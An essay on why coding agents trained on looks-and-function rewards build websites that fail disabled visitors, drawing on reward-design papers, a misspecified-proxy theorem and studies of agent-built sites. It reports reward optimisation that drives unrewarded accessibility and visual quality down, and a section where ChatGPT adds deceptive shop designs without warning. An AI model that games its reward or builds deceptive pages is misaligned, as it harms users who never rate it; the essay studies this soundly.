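# Aligning coding agents with end users who never give feedback: the case of accessibility

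## Who gives feedback to a coding agent, and what web accessibility requires

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to plan, write, run and check code with little step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. A person describes the software in ordinary language, the agent builds it, and the person accepts the result or sends it back. That person is the developer, whether or not they write software for a living.

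*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes "vibe coding" as building software through prompts alone. Professionals use it to save time, and it lets people who have never learned to read code publish a website. These people can tell whether a page looks right and its functions work, but visitors may depend on parts of the code that affect neither its appearance nor those functions. The visitors are absent end users, who use the finished software but never prompt, rate or correct the agent that wrote it. Disabled visitors are a clear example, because a fault that a developer cannot see on the screen may stop them from using the page at all.

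### Where an agent's feedback comes from

In pretraining, an agent's underlying model learns to imitate an enormous collection of text, including public code, by predicting what comes next. It picks up both good and bad practices from that code, and public web code often contains accessibility errors. WebAIM, a non-profit accessibility organisation, runs an automated checker every year on the home pages of the top million websites. In 2026 it found an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 the year before. The web designer Matthias Ott's comparison of the yearly results shows that the share of these pages with at least one detectable failure has never fallen below 94.8% since 2019, and that the same six types of error, including faint text and empty buttons, still make up 96% of what the checker finds. These figures describe the live web rather than any laboratory's training set, but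 a model that learned from public web code learned from a lot of code like this.

The next source of feedback is people's comparisons of responses. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes the usual form of this preference data. Each record (x, y₁, y₂, z) contains a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label z, which is 1 if the rater judged the first response better and 0 if they judged the second better. A laboratory uses many such records to fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores any response y to a prompt x, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Large companies employ full-time annotators to supply the labels, and ChatGPT also occasionally asks its users to choose between two answers. Cai and Li call these users end users because they use the chatbot, but when the chatbot is writing a website, they are the website's developers. Cai and Li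 interpret the probability that y₁ beats y₂ as the share of the whole human population that would prefer y₁, but the labels come only from people who typed the prompt or took the annotation job.

Code can also be judged without a human, because a program can run it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a procedure gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 on how researchers choose that reward. Some use tools, chiefly compilers and test suites. Others measure similarity to a reference solution, or use a learned evaluator such as a preference model. Where the code can run, Masud and colleagues recommend tests as the main reward, with the other signals in a supporting role. One system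 they describe, Posterior-GRPO, counts its preference signal only after the code has passed its tests. They list correctness, coverage, security, readability and human preference as goals for rewards. They do not list accessibility, although an accessibility checker is also a tool and could supply a reward in the same way.

The last source of feedback is the developer at work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor turned developers' reactions into rewards for its agent model, Composer. Cursor put a version of the model into use, collected billions of tokens of interaction and had an updated version ready about five hours later. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and developers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor still trained Composer mainly in simulated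 coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues say that the hardest thing to simulate is the user, meaning the person who oversees and directs the agent. Cursor had earlier trained its autocomplete model in a similar way, using over 400 million requests a day and whether developers accepted or rejected the suggestions.

The visitor to the finished website gives none of this feedback. A rater may happen to be blind, and a developer may pass on a complaint, but none of the four arrangements depends on either. The developer could in principle look after the visitor's interests. In *CodeA11y*, Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) watched 16 developers try tasks from two real websites, with and without the assistant GitHub Copilot. Each task needed accessibility work that its description did not mention. Fourteen of the 16 were unfamiliar with the main accessibility standard. The developers tended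 not to ask Copilot for accessible code and could not verify whether the code it gave them was accessible. Nearly all were students at one university, so the study provides little evidence about experienced professionals. It may provide more about the vibe coders whom Huq and colleagues have in mind.

### One button and the people who need to press it

Web accessibility concerns whether people with disabilities can perceive, operate and understand a page. Much of it depends on information that never appears on the screen. When a browser loads a page, it draws the visible page and also builds an accessibility tree, a structured description of the page's elements. For each control, the tree gives a role (what kind of control it is, such as a button or a checkbox), an accessible name (the text that identifies it) and its states (such as whether it is ticked or can receive keyboard focus). Assistive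 technology, which is software or hardware that helps disabled people use a computer, relies on this description.

Suppose a clinic wants a button for booking appointments. An agent could write it like this:

```html
<div class="btn" onclick="book()">Book appointment</div>
```

A `div` is a generic box with no meaning of its own. The `class` attribute attaches the styling that makes it look like a button, and `onclick` names the function to run when someone clicks. HTML also has an element made for the purpose:

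```html
<button type="button" class="btn" onclick="book()">Book appointment</button>
```

With suitable styling, the two look the same. A sighted person with a mouse can click either one and get an appointment. Both pass an automated test that triggers a click and checks for the booking, and both would also pass most developers' own inspection.

Someone who cannot use a mouse, perhaps because of a tremor, moves between controls with the Tab key and presses Enter or Space to activate one. The native button responds to these keys without extra code. Tab skips the `div`, so this person cannot book unless the page offers another way.

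A blind person using a screen reader, software that turns the page into speech or braille, hears "Book appointment, button" for the native version. In *The Gift You Do NOT Want*, Murg compared such a pair in Firefox's accessibility tree. The `div` had the role "generic" and no accessible name, even though it contained text. A screen reader can still read out that text, but nothing identifies it as a button. Some screen readers, including the widely used NVDA, may add the word "clickable" when an element has a click handler, which hints that it can be pressed but doesn't identify what kind of control it is.

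Speech input is mostly for people who can see the screen but have limited use of their hands. TPGi's *Testing with speech recognition* describes three ways they can use a control. The quickest is to say "Click" followed by the words on the control, which the software matches against accessible names. If that fails, they can speak keyboard commands such as "Tab", but these don't help with a control that Tab skips. The last option is the mouse grid, which lays nine numbered squares over the screen. The user says a number, a smaller grid appears inside that square, and this repeats until the pointer is over the target, so a single click takes several commands. Results vary with the software. Pega, a business software company, found that the speech program Dragon treats event-handler attributes such as `onclick` as a sign that an element is interactive, so a Dragon user might still reach this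 `div`. If the agent had attached the same function from a separate script, there would be no such attribute for Dragon to detect.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), turn these experiences into requirements. W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* describes the current version, 2.2, which has 13 guidelines under four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline has success criteria, which are testable requirements at one of three levels. Sitebrunch, a website that tracks the standard, lists 86 criteria, with 31 at level A (the most basic) and 24 at level AA, which leaves 31 at AAA. A site that aims for AA must also meet the level A criteria.

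The clickable `div` fails two criteria at level A. Criterion 2.1.1 requires that people can operate the page from a keyboard. Criterion 4.1.2 requires that software can determine every control's name and role, set any state the user can set, and receive notice of changes (W3C, *Understanding SC 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value (Level A)*). Standard HTML controls already satisfy 4.1.2 when developers use them as specified.

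An agent that has already written the `div` can try to repair it with ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that tell assistive technology what an element is, what it is called and what state it is in. Adding `role="button"` changes the role in the accessibility tree and also lets the element take its name from its text. It changes nothing else. In the words of W3C's *Read Me First*, "A role is a promise": the attribute tells people that the element behaves like a button, and the author still has to write the behaviour. A full repair needs `tabindex="0"`, so that Tab stops at the element, and code for both keys:

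```html
<div id="book" class="btn" role="button" tabindex="0"
     onclick="book()">Book appointment</div>
```

```js
const control = document.getElementById('book');
control.addEventListener('keydown', e => {
  if (e.key === 'Enter') book();
  if (e.key === ' ') e.preventDefault(); // stop Space from scrolling
});
control.addEventListener('keyup', e => {
  if (e.key === ' ') book();
});
```

Even this version has a fault, which Murg found by testing with a keyboard. If someone presses Space on a different element and focus moves to the `div` before they release the key, the `div` activates and the clinic receives a booking nobody intended. A native button does not activate in this case. The fault does not appear in the accessibility tree, which is one example of why a clean report from an automated checker does not show that people can use a page.

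ARIA can also damage a control that worked. Suppose the agent writes a proper `<button>` with the visible text "Book appointment" and adds `aria-label="Schedule a visit"`. The label replaces the visible text as the accessible name. A blind user hears "Schedule a visit, button" and can still use it. But when a speech-input user reads the visible text and says "Click book appointment", the software finds no match. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* explains that the accessible name has to contain the visible text. TPGi adds that some software, such as Voice Control on Apple's phones, recognises the control only if the name begins with the visible text, so a page can meet the criterion and still not work for some speech-input users.

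Then there is the colour of the label, which matters to people who use no assistive technology but see poorly. WCAG measures the contrast between text and background as

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The ratio runs from 1 to 21. Criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, asks for at least 4.5 for ordinary text and 3 for large text. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* gives the reasoning. Older standards set 3 as the minimum for people with normal vision, and researchers had found that 20/40 eyesight, typical at around the age of 80, goes with a loss of contrast sensitivity of about 1.5 times. Three times 1.5 is 4.5.

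If the clinic's button has a white label on a grey background (#777777), the luminances are 1 and about 0.184, and the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.234, or 4.48. The button fails the 4.5 threshold because W3C does not allow rounding up. A slightly darker grey, #767676, gives 4.54 and passes. The threshold is reasonable, but hardly anyone could tell the two greys apart, and text does not suddenly become easier to read at 4.5.

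### Many needs, and why they make a useful test

The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Disability* (2023) reports that about 1.3 billion people, 16% of the world's population, experience significant disability. Many disabilities don't affect how a person uses a website, so this figure doesn't measure how many people a clickable `div` shuts out. WHO treats disability as the result of an interaction between a health condition and a person's surroundings. A web page is part of those surroundings, which is why the person with the tremor can book on one version of the clinic's page but not the other.

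Disabled people also don't share a single need that an agent could learn once. A keyboard user needs focus to land on a button, a blind user also needs the button to have a role and a name, and a speech user needs that name to match the text on the screen. One person may have several of these needs at once. W3C's *Cognitive and learning* includes Elias among its example users, a retiree with low vision, a hand tremor and mild short-term memory loss. Needs can also conflict. W3C notes that some people with cognitive disabilities need colour combinations with low contrast, the opposite of what criterion 1.4.3 requires, and it encourages authors to let visitors adjust the colours.

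Accessibility is nonetheless a good case for studying how an agent could serve people who give it no feedback. It has a detailed public standard, which international bodies have adopted and many laws draw on. Programs can check part of that standard in seconds at almost no cost, so researchers can compare thousands of generated pages and could use the result as a reward. The people affected can also be identified, so a laboratory that wants to know whether a page works with a screen reader can ask people who use one every day. Other absent end users are harder to serve. Someone who has an old phone and a slow connection, or who reads the page in a second language, may be served just as badly by what an agent builds, but has no comparably detailed standard. A method that fails for accessibility is therefore unlikely to work better for these users, and even a successful method may not work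 for them because it may depend on advantages they lack.

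## How an interest that nobody rates drops out of training

Disabled visitors give a coding agent no feedback, but the agent could still serve them well if it picked up good habits from its training text and kept them regardless of what its raters care about. To see when that is likely, suppose a page has three attributes: how it looks, whether its functions work, and whether disabled people can use it. The reward depends only on the first two. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that in a general version of this problem, the unrewarded attribute ends up as low as it can go. Their proof assumes that all the attributes compete for the same limited resources, which is only partly true of web accessibility.

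### Spending a fixed budget on two attributes out of three

In the model, a person relies on a machine to improve a state of the world, s, which has L attributes. The person's utility, U(s), increases with each attribute. Nobody can list everything they care about, so the machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a minimum value. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also increases with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. It keeps changing the state until the proxy can go no higher.

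Under these assumptions, if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

To put numbers on this, give an agent 9 units of effort to spend on a page, and let the page's utility be

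U = √looks + √function + √accessibility

Because of the square roots, the first unit of effort on an attribute does more good than the ninth. The reward is the same sum without its last term.

| How the agent spends its effort | Looks | Function | Accessibility | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| Mostly on rated attributes | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
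| Only on rated attributes | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The last row has the highest reward and the lowest utility. Moving one unit of effort back to accessibility would raise utility by 0.76 but lower the reward by 0.24, so more training on this reward will never produce that change.

A rise in total utility can also hide a loss of accessibility. Suppose that before training the agent spent 1 unit on each attribute and left the other 6 unused, for a utility of 3. Training then raises utility to 4.24 while accessibility falls from 1 to 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving a missing attribute to its minimum may even be optimal. But their model has one person who cares about all the attributes, so whoever loses accessibility also gains from the better looks. On the clinic's booking page from the previous section, sighted people who use a mouse benefit while the person with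 the tremor is harmed.

A stronger theorem in the same paper shows that, for any level of utility, however low, the machine ends up below it if some missing attribute has a low enough minimum. This holds when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The worked example doesn't meet these conditions, since effort cannot go below zero. A minimum of zero seems about right for most web pages, because the worst a booking page usually does to a blind visitor is stop them from booking, though that can be serious if they need the appointment.

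Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the missing attributes at their starting levels, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. They concede that this is difficult when the missing attributes are many and unknown. The second is to replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the current state and includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility from a little more of an attribute, divided by how much of the budget it uses. In the example, an attribute that receives x units of effort has a sensitivity of 1/(2√x). In the middle row of the table, sensitivity is 0.25 for looks and for function but 0.5 for accessibility, so accessibility belongs in the next reward. They show that updating the proxy this way works if the machine doesn't waste resources and makes only limited changes between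 updates.

But the person has to see the state before they can know to ask for a new reward. Cursor already retrains its agent on developers' reactions within hours, so its training is highly interactive. Even so, a developer who can't tell the clinic's two buttons apart can't know that accessibility has fallen to zero, so they have no reason to ask for a new reward.

Human workers also get incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses economic and legal research on contracts, which never cover every case, to argue that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem and not just bad engineering. When a contract doesn't cover a case, people rely on what their community considers wrong. A web designer hired by the clinic may use a real button without being told, because the law or the norms of the trade require it. An agent might do the same if it learned those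 norms in pretraining, but a reward that leaves them out won't strengthen them.

### Accessibility that costs nothing

The assumption of a shared budget fails for the clinic's button. The native `<button>` is 20 characters longer than the clickable `div`, but using it does not worsen looks or function. An agent that has already maximized both looks and function can still swap one element for the other, so the proof does not apply.

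The effect depends on how training uses the reward. Several recent methods generate a group of pages for the same request and compare each page's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the code of above-average pages more likely and that of below-average pages less likely. If two pages differ only in the element behind one button, they get the same reward and training treats them alike. On average, then, the model's choice of element does not change. The model learned that choice from public web pages, nearly all of which have detectable accessibility errors.

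Training can still shift the choice when the choice correlates with something the reward does measure. If the best-looking pages tend to come from a coding style that builds every control out of `div`s, training will make that style, and so `div`s, more common. Or training may favour native controls because pages that use them break less often, even though nobody asked for accessibility. The formal argument doesn't establish which of these is more common.

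Other parts of accessibility do take effort. If a page lets people sort a list by dragging, it also needs a way to sort the list from the keyboard. When a dialog opens, the keyboard focus should move into it, and should return to the right place when it closes. The agent has to write and test this code, and a mouse user would never notice if it were missing. The budget model fits these cases fairly well. Text contrast is different because it can conflict with a rated attribute. If the judge of a page's looks prefers pale grey text, the agent can earn more reward by making text harder to read.

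A reward for looks and function should therefore have little effect on the use of native buttons, discourage extra work to support keyboard users, and push contrast toward whatever the people or models judging the screenshots prefer. These are predictions from the mechanism, and how much they matter in practice depends on what the rewards contain.

### What rewards for interface code contain

Little of the research on rewards covers interface code. Masud and colleagues sort the papers they surveyed into a table with ten families of tasks, from program repair to code search, and none is for interfaces. They usually choose tests as the main reward for code that can run, but tests cannot show whether a page looks good, so researchers who train models to write web pages have added other signals.

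Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, published one of the more complete rewards. For a page with code c and specification p it is

r(c, p) = 0.6 r_v + 0.3 r_u + 0.1 r_m

with some penalties, for example for invalid code. The first term, r_v, comes from a vision model that scores a screenshot. Its rubric gives up to two points for design and up to two for visible components such as forms and charts, with up to one more for polish, and it deducts points for uneven spacing or broken images. The last term, r_m, gives small bonuses for a richer code structure and for handling events.

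The middle term, r_u, measures whether the page works. A script lists the interactive elements, a vision model looks at a labelled screenshot and proposes actions, and the script carries them out. An action succeeds if it has an observable effect, such as new text on the page, and r_u is the share of actions that succeed. The script looks for standard controls and links, and for anything with an `onclick` attribute or a pointer cursor. The clinic's `div` has an `onclick` attribute, so the script would find it, click it and record a success, just as it would for the native button. The two versions also look the same. If their screenshot scores 0.8 and every action succeeds, each version gets 0.48 for looks and 0.30 for function, and nothing in the description of r_m would distinguish them. Training with the reward does improve what it measures, raising a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy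 on ordinary web interfaces from 26.1% to 41.8%.

Other rewards are for a narrower task, turning a picture of a page into code. The one in Lai, Xiong and colleagues' *WebRenderBench* (2025) weights the position of elements at 0.6, their alignment in groups at 0.2 and their style at 0.2. It pairs each visible element with its counterpart on the original page by text, position and size. Lai and colleagues did not pair elements by their HTML tags because different code can produce the same page, and code from live sites is often messy. This makes sense for measuring layout, but using a `div` in place of a button then has almost no effect on the score. The pairing also leaves out accessible names that never appear on the screen. And since style includes the colours of the text and its background, a model that darkened faint text to meet the contrast requirement would score lower than one that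 copied the fault.

In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) generate several versions of a page and have a vision model judge, pair by pair, which is closer to the target picture. A version's reward rises by one for each win and by half for each tie, and code that does not render gets −1. Two versions that look identical should tie. Lai and colleagues include a small penalty for moving away from the original model, which should slow the loss of good coding habits but preserves bad ones just as well. Yang and colleagues leave out this penalty so that it doesn't hold back visual improvement.

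People can also judge the pages directly. Tsai and colleagues describe WebDev Arena, which collects over 10,000 requests for websites and has voters choose between two models' attempts. The votes might partly track accessibility if the models that write careful HTML also build the pages people like. But a sighted voter using a mouse has no reason to prefer one of the clinic's buttons over the other. Voters who rely on a keyboard or a screen reader would notice the difference, but the rest could easily outvote them. The votes are therefore weak evidence about accessibility unless someone also tests the winning pages for it.

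### A neglected attribute that researchers did measure

None of these experiments tracked accessibility during training, but two of them show what happened when the reward left out either looks or function. Tsai and colleagues found that training only on screenshot scores produced pages that looked good but often didn't work, while training only on interaction tests produced pages that worked but looked plain. When they increased the weight on interaction, the share of pages that passed every proposed action rose from about 28% to 37%, and visual scores fell.

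In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mostly on requests for small browser games. An agent played each game, and a model judge turned the results into a reward. On a separate benchmark, the trained model's score for function rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but its score for looks fell from 81.5 to 71.3. Looks had some part in the reward, since the judge saw screenshots and was supposed to consider visual quality. But the judge tended to overlook a decline in looks when the game worked better, and the model learned to simplify its designs.

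Wang and colleagues then had a second judge compare each page with a well-designed reference and subtract points from pages that looked clearly worse. The score for looks recovered to 82.3, while the score for function slipped to 58.2, still above where it had started. Giving more credit to the code that ran during successful actions then raised looks to 87.5 and function to 63.2.

So the model could have improved on both attributes, yet its score for looks fell by ten points while looks were not part of the reward. This is worse than the budget argument would suggest, because the decline began well before the model ran out of room to improve both. It is also more hopeful, because adding looks to the reward did not require giving up the gains in function.

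Wang and colleagues noticed the decline only because their games benchmark scored looks separately. Over the same stage of training, accuracy on WebGen-Bench, which tests whether ordinary websites meet their specifications, rose from 48.8 to 52.2. Anyone who followed only that score would have seen progress. Accessibility could likewise get better or worse during training without the usual scores showing which. An accessibility checker could provide a score for it, at least for the faults that a program can detect.

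Code for keyboard users has a further disadvantage under the credit scheme, because it can get extra credit only if the testing agent triggers it. Wang and colleagues' agent can press keys, which games need, but it chooses its actions from screenshots and can click a button it sees instead of using the keyboard.

### Deceptive designs and insecure code

Like disabled visitors, an online shop's customers have to use generated software but don't rate the agent that wrote it. The shop's pages may contain deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, which steer people into choices that benefit a business at their expense, for example by making a membership hard to cancel.

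In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to build part of a fictitious web shop with ChatGPT and then improve it for a business goal, such as selling more. The participants worded their prompts neutrally and did not ask for tricks. All 20 pages contained at least one deceptive design, five on average, and ChatGPT gave no warnings. Only four participants voiced concerns, and most found the results satisfactory. If a laboratory had used their reactions as preference data, training would have rewarded the deceptive designs.

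*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether business goals in the prompt lead models to produce deceptive designs. It used 1,080 shop components from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A third of the prompts listed business goals, a third listed usability principles, and a third mentioned nobody's interests. Designers checked each component against a published list of deceptive strategies.

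| Interests in the prompt | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Business | 68.3% |
| None | 52.5% |
| Users | 46.7% |

Business goals made a clear difference, but the gap between the last two rows was not statistically significant. A smaller follow-up tested six types of component on two of the models. The rate fell from 54.2% to 38.9% with a longer list of human values, such as privacy and informed consent, but the differences between the prompts in this test were not significant.

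The 52.5% figure should be read with some care, because every prompt asked for a component that closely resembled a real shop's, and real shops use these tricks. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur and Acar, 2019) found 1,818 instances on about 11,000 shopping sites, although the two studies searched so differently that their totals aren't comparable. Chen and colleagues also used a broad definition. Their most common item was colour that encourages an action, such as a bright red button, which many people would not call deception. The models are now several generations old. Still, some findings are hard to excuse. Two thirds of the membership sign-up forms collected personal data without a privacy policy, and some shopping carts had no way to remove an item.

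A missing "remove" button resembles an accessibility failure, since in both cases the page lacks something its visitors need. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes bad design, which comes from a lack of experience or knowledge, from deceptive design, which intentionally favours the owner or designer over the user. This distinction is hard to apply to generated code, because the developer may not have intended to deceive anyone. The owner's interest is a more useful guide. A shop may earn more if customers cannot easily remove items or cancel, so its owner's feedback can push an agent towards deception. Hardly any shop gains from a checkout that blind customers cannot use, so an owner who learns of that fault has a reason to want it fixed, if only to make the sale.

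Insecure code is closer to accessibility in this respect. If a flaw in the clinic's page exposes patients' records, both the patients and the clinic suffer, and the damage can far exceed the value of the page. Earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues found that generated code can contain such vulnerabilities, and a page that leaks records can still look good and take bookings. In the formal model, security has a much lower minimum than accessibility, so the theorem about very large losses is more relevant to security.

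The three problems also differ in how easy they are to detect and turn into a reward. For security, Masud and colleagues report that running the code often gives no reliable signal, so training tends to rely on labelled examples of known flaws. The designers in Chen and colleagues' study disagreed a good deal about what counted as deceptive until they refined their definitions. Accessibility has a public standard, and programs can check compliance with part of it.

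The people affected also differ in how readily they notice the problem. Customers often fail to recognise a deceptive design, and patients may not learn of a leak until long after it happens. A keyboard user who cannot reach the booking button knows at once that something is wrong and could tell the developer exactly where they got stuck.

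## How accessible agents' websites are when nobody asks for accessibility

If training rarely rewards accessibility, agents are likely to build websites that work well but exclude some people. In the most thorough test of this, Huq and colleagues had coding agents build 90 websites in 2026 without mentioning accessibility. They then ran accessibility checkers, rule-based programs that scan a page for detectable failures of WCAG. All 90 sites had failures, although 80 passed every functional test.

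### Ninety websites from three descriptions

The agents built a course catalogue with a panel for documents and videos, a meal planner with recipe forms and a shopping list, and a travel journal with interactive charts. To choose typical projects, Huq and colleagues looked at 748 websites on GitHub that showed traces of AI assistance. In their prompts, which were 225 to 680 words long, they described features but not how to build them. For the catalogue, for example, they asked for an area where course material stays in view and left the choice of HTML element to the agent.

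Huq and colleagues combined three agents (Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode) with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max) and several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does. They tried 22 combinations on each project and ran four of them two more times, for a total of 30 sites per project.

For each site, a model wrote a scripted journey, such as creating a recipe and adding it to the weekly plan. Three checkers (axe-core, IBM's Equal Access and QualWeb) scanned the page at checkpoints along the way, because a scan of the opening page alone would miss a faulty form that appears three clicks later. Huq and colleagues merged the three reports by element and used the same journeys to test whether the site's functions worked.

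The average site had 80.43 elements with a violation, meaning a failure that a checker reported. The cleanest site had two and the worst had 425. Across all the sites, the checkers found failures of 13 success criteria. These were the most common:

| Success criterion | What goes wrong | Sites affected (of 90) | Faulty elements per affected site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.3 Contrast | Text is too faint against its background | 90 | 62.71 |
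| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | Software cannot tell what a control is or what it is called | 58 | 14.86 |
| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | The code lacks structure that the screen shows | 37 | 5.43 |
| 2.5.3 Label in Name | A control's accessible name leaves out its visible text | 36 | 8.69 |
| 3.1.1 Language of Page | The page does not declare its language | 29 | 1.00 |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | Something does not work from the keyboard | 22 | 1.32 |

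Faint text accounts for nearly four fifths of the faulty elements. Much of it seems to come from an agent picking one pale colour for secondary text and then using it for dates, table headers and buttons throughout the site.

The other faults depended more on what each site had to do. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, form fields lacked reliable names or labels, and eight planners had buttons with no name. Charts in 25 of the travel journals had faults such as missing names. In 18 of the catalogues, keyboard users could not scroll part of the page. One catalogue's logo button caused the same problem for speech-input users as the clinic's mislabelled button. It showed "EpochHistory, in context", but its accessible name was "Go to course catalog".

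### Why a site that scores 88 may be unusable

Huq and colleagues also gave each site an accessibility score:

S = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB) / 2)

Violation prevalence (VP) is the share of the site's elements that have a violation. Criterion breadth (CB) is the share of the checkers' criteria that the site fails at least once. Including CB keeps a single fault, repeated many times, from dominating the score. The sites' scores averaged 88.33 and ranged from 73.87 to 97.24.

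The formula treats all elements alike, so a score of 88 doesn't mean a site is 88% accessible. Suppose the clinic from earlier has a site with 200 elements, checked against 40 criteria. Huq and colleagues don't state how many criteria their checkers cover, but their averages imply about 40.

| Faults on the clinic's site | VP | CB | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 faulty elements and 4 failed criteria, but the booking button works | 0.14 | 0.10 | 88 |
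| 28 faulty elements and 4 failed criteria, and the booking button is one of them | 0.14 | 0.10 | 88 |
| The only fault is a booking button made from a clickable `div` | 0.005 | 0.05 | 97.25 |

The person with the tremor, who relies on a keyboard, may be able to book an appointment on only one of the two sites that score 88. They also can't book on the site that scores 97.25, although its score equals that of the best site in the study. That site would score 100 if no checker detected its clickable `div`.

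The score also improves when a site gains error-free elements. WebAIM (2025) reports a similar measure, errors divided by page elements, in its yearly survey of home pages, but warns that it is unreliable on its own because extra `div`s lower it without removing any errors. Adding 200 error-free elements to the clinic's site would raise its score from 88 to 91.5 without making the site easier to use.

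The score is more useful for comparing sites that serve the same purpose, since they need roughly the same elements. It can't show how many people could finish a task, but three blind people who tried some of the sites ran into obstacles.

### Agents that think about accessibility but do not check it

Accessibility scores varied more by model than by agent. Across nine sites per model, Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85, DeepSeek 90.20, Qwen 89.19 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77. The three agents all averaged between 88.88 and 89.94.

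Higher reasoning effort did not clearly improve accessibility. Sites averaged 89.47 at high effort, 88.44 at medium and 88.06 at low, and the differences were not statistically significant. Huq and colleagues report the same p-value, 0.823, for effort and for the choice of agent, so one may be a misprint. Either way, the test could not have detected a small benefit, because it had only nine sites per level of effort, and when Huq and colleagues repeated an identical request, the best and worst of three attempts differed by 6.6 points on average.

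A site's functional score was also unrelated to its accessibility score. This fits the argument about rewards in the previous section, because an agent can learn to pass functional tests without getting better at what those tests don't measure.

An average run had about 79 actions, and 38 of them were for verification, such as opening the finished site and trying its features. Huq and colleagues also had summaries of the model's reasoning for 81 of the 90 runs, and 39 of these mentioned accessibility, usually in connection with accessible names and ARIA. But the agent did not check accessibility in any of the 90 runs, even though agents can install and run free accessibility checkers such as axe-core.

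The models had some awareness of accessibility, since they mentioned it unprompted in nearly half the readable runs, though seldom more than two or three times per run. Mentioning it made little difference to the score. Runs that did so averaged 89.73, compared with 88.61 for all readable runs, and the number of mentions was not significantly linked to the score. The agents behaved as though they had to confirm that the "Add recipe" button worked before they could finish, but accessibility was only good practice to keep in mind while writing the code.

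Runs with more verification scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.31. None of that verification concerned accessibility, so the correlation may exist only because some models are both more thorough and better at writing HTML.

In 2024, checking accessibility was still the developer's job. Mowar and colleagues watched 16 developers assemble code from GitHub Copilot's suggestions. The developers rarely asked for accessibility, and some left in placeholder attributes they were supposed to replace. Agents now assemble and test the code themselves, so developers have even fewer chances to notice a fault. But an agent that already spends half its actions on testing could easily include an accessibility check.

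### Thirty-seven models on single pages

AIMAC, the AI Model Accessibility Checker, tests far more models on a simpler task. The GAAD Foundation, a digital accessibility non-profit, asked 37 models to write one page in each of 28 categories, again with no accessibility guidance. It ran axe-core on every page and converted the violations into points called debt, so lower is better.

A violation that completely blocks some people, such as a form field without a label, counts as critical and starts at 5 points. A serious violation, such as faint text, starts at 2. If the same type of violation occurs N times on a page, its debt is

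debt = b × (1 + k × log₂ N)

where b is the starting number of points and k is 0.75 for critical violations, 0.33 for contrast and 0.5 for other serious violations. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of N adds the same amount. Eight contrast failures therefore score 2 × (1 + 0.33 × 3) = 3.98, while a single unlabelled field scores 5 × (1 + 0.75 × 0) = 5. A page would need 24 contrast failures to outweigh that one field.

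This deals with blocked tasks better than Huq and colleagues' score does, because a fault that stops someone from filling in a form counts for more than a lot of slightly faint text. But a model's final grade is the median score of its 28 pages, which hides blocked tasks in another way. The model's 13 worst pages could become impossible to use with a screen reader without changing its grade.

The leaderboard dates from 19 January 2026. A few of its entries show the range:

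| Model | Debt | Cost of generating 28 pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.77 | $95.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 3.05 | $1.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.47 | $2.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.06 | $19.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10.65 | $3.35 |

A page with three contrast failures and no other violations would have a debt of 3.05, so the best models wrote fairly clean pages by this measure, though none had a debt of zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in last place, produced 47 links without accessible names and 29 unlabelled form controls across its pages.

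Neither a model's price nor its general ability reliably predicted how accessible its websites were. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model from the same family, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did worse than the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The GAAD Foundation suggests that as models get better at visual design, they face a trade-off between beauty and accessibility. That would fit the earlier prediction about faint text, but the benchmark doesn't measure beauty, so the explanation is still a guess.

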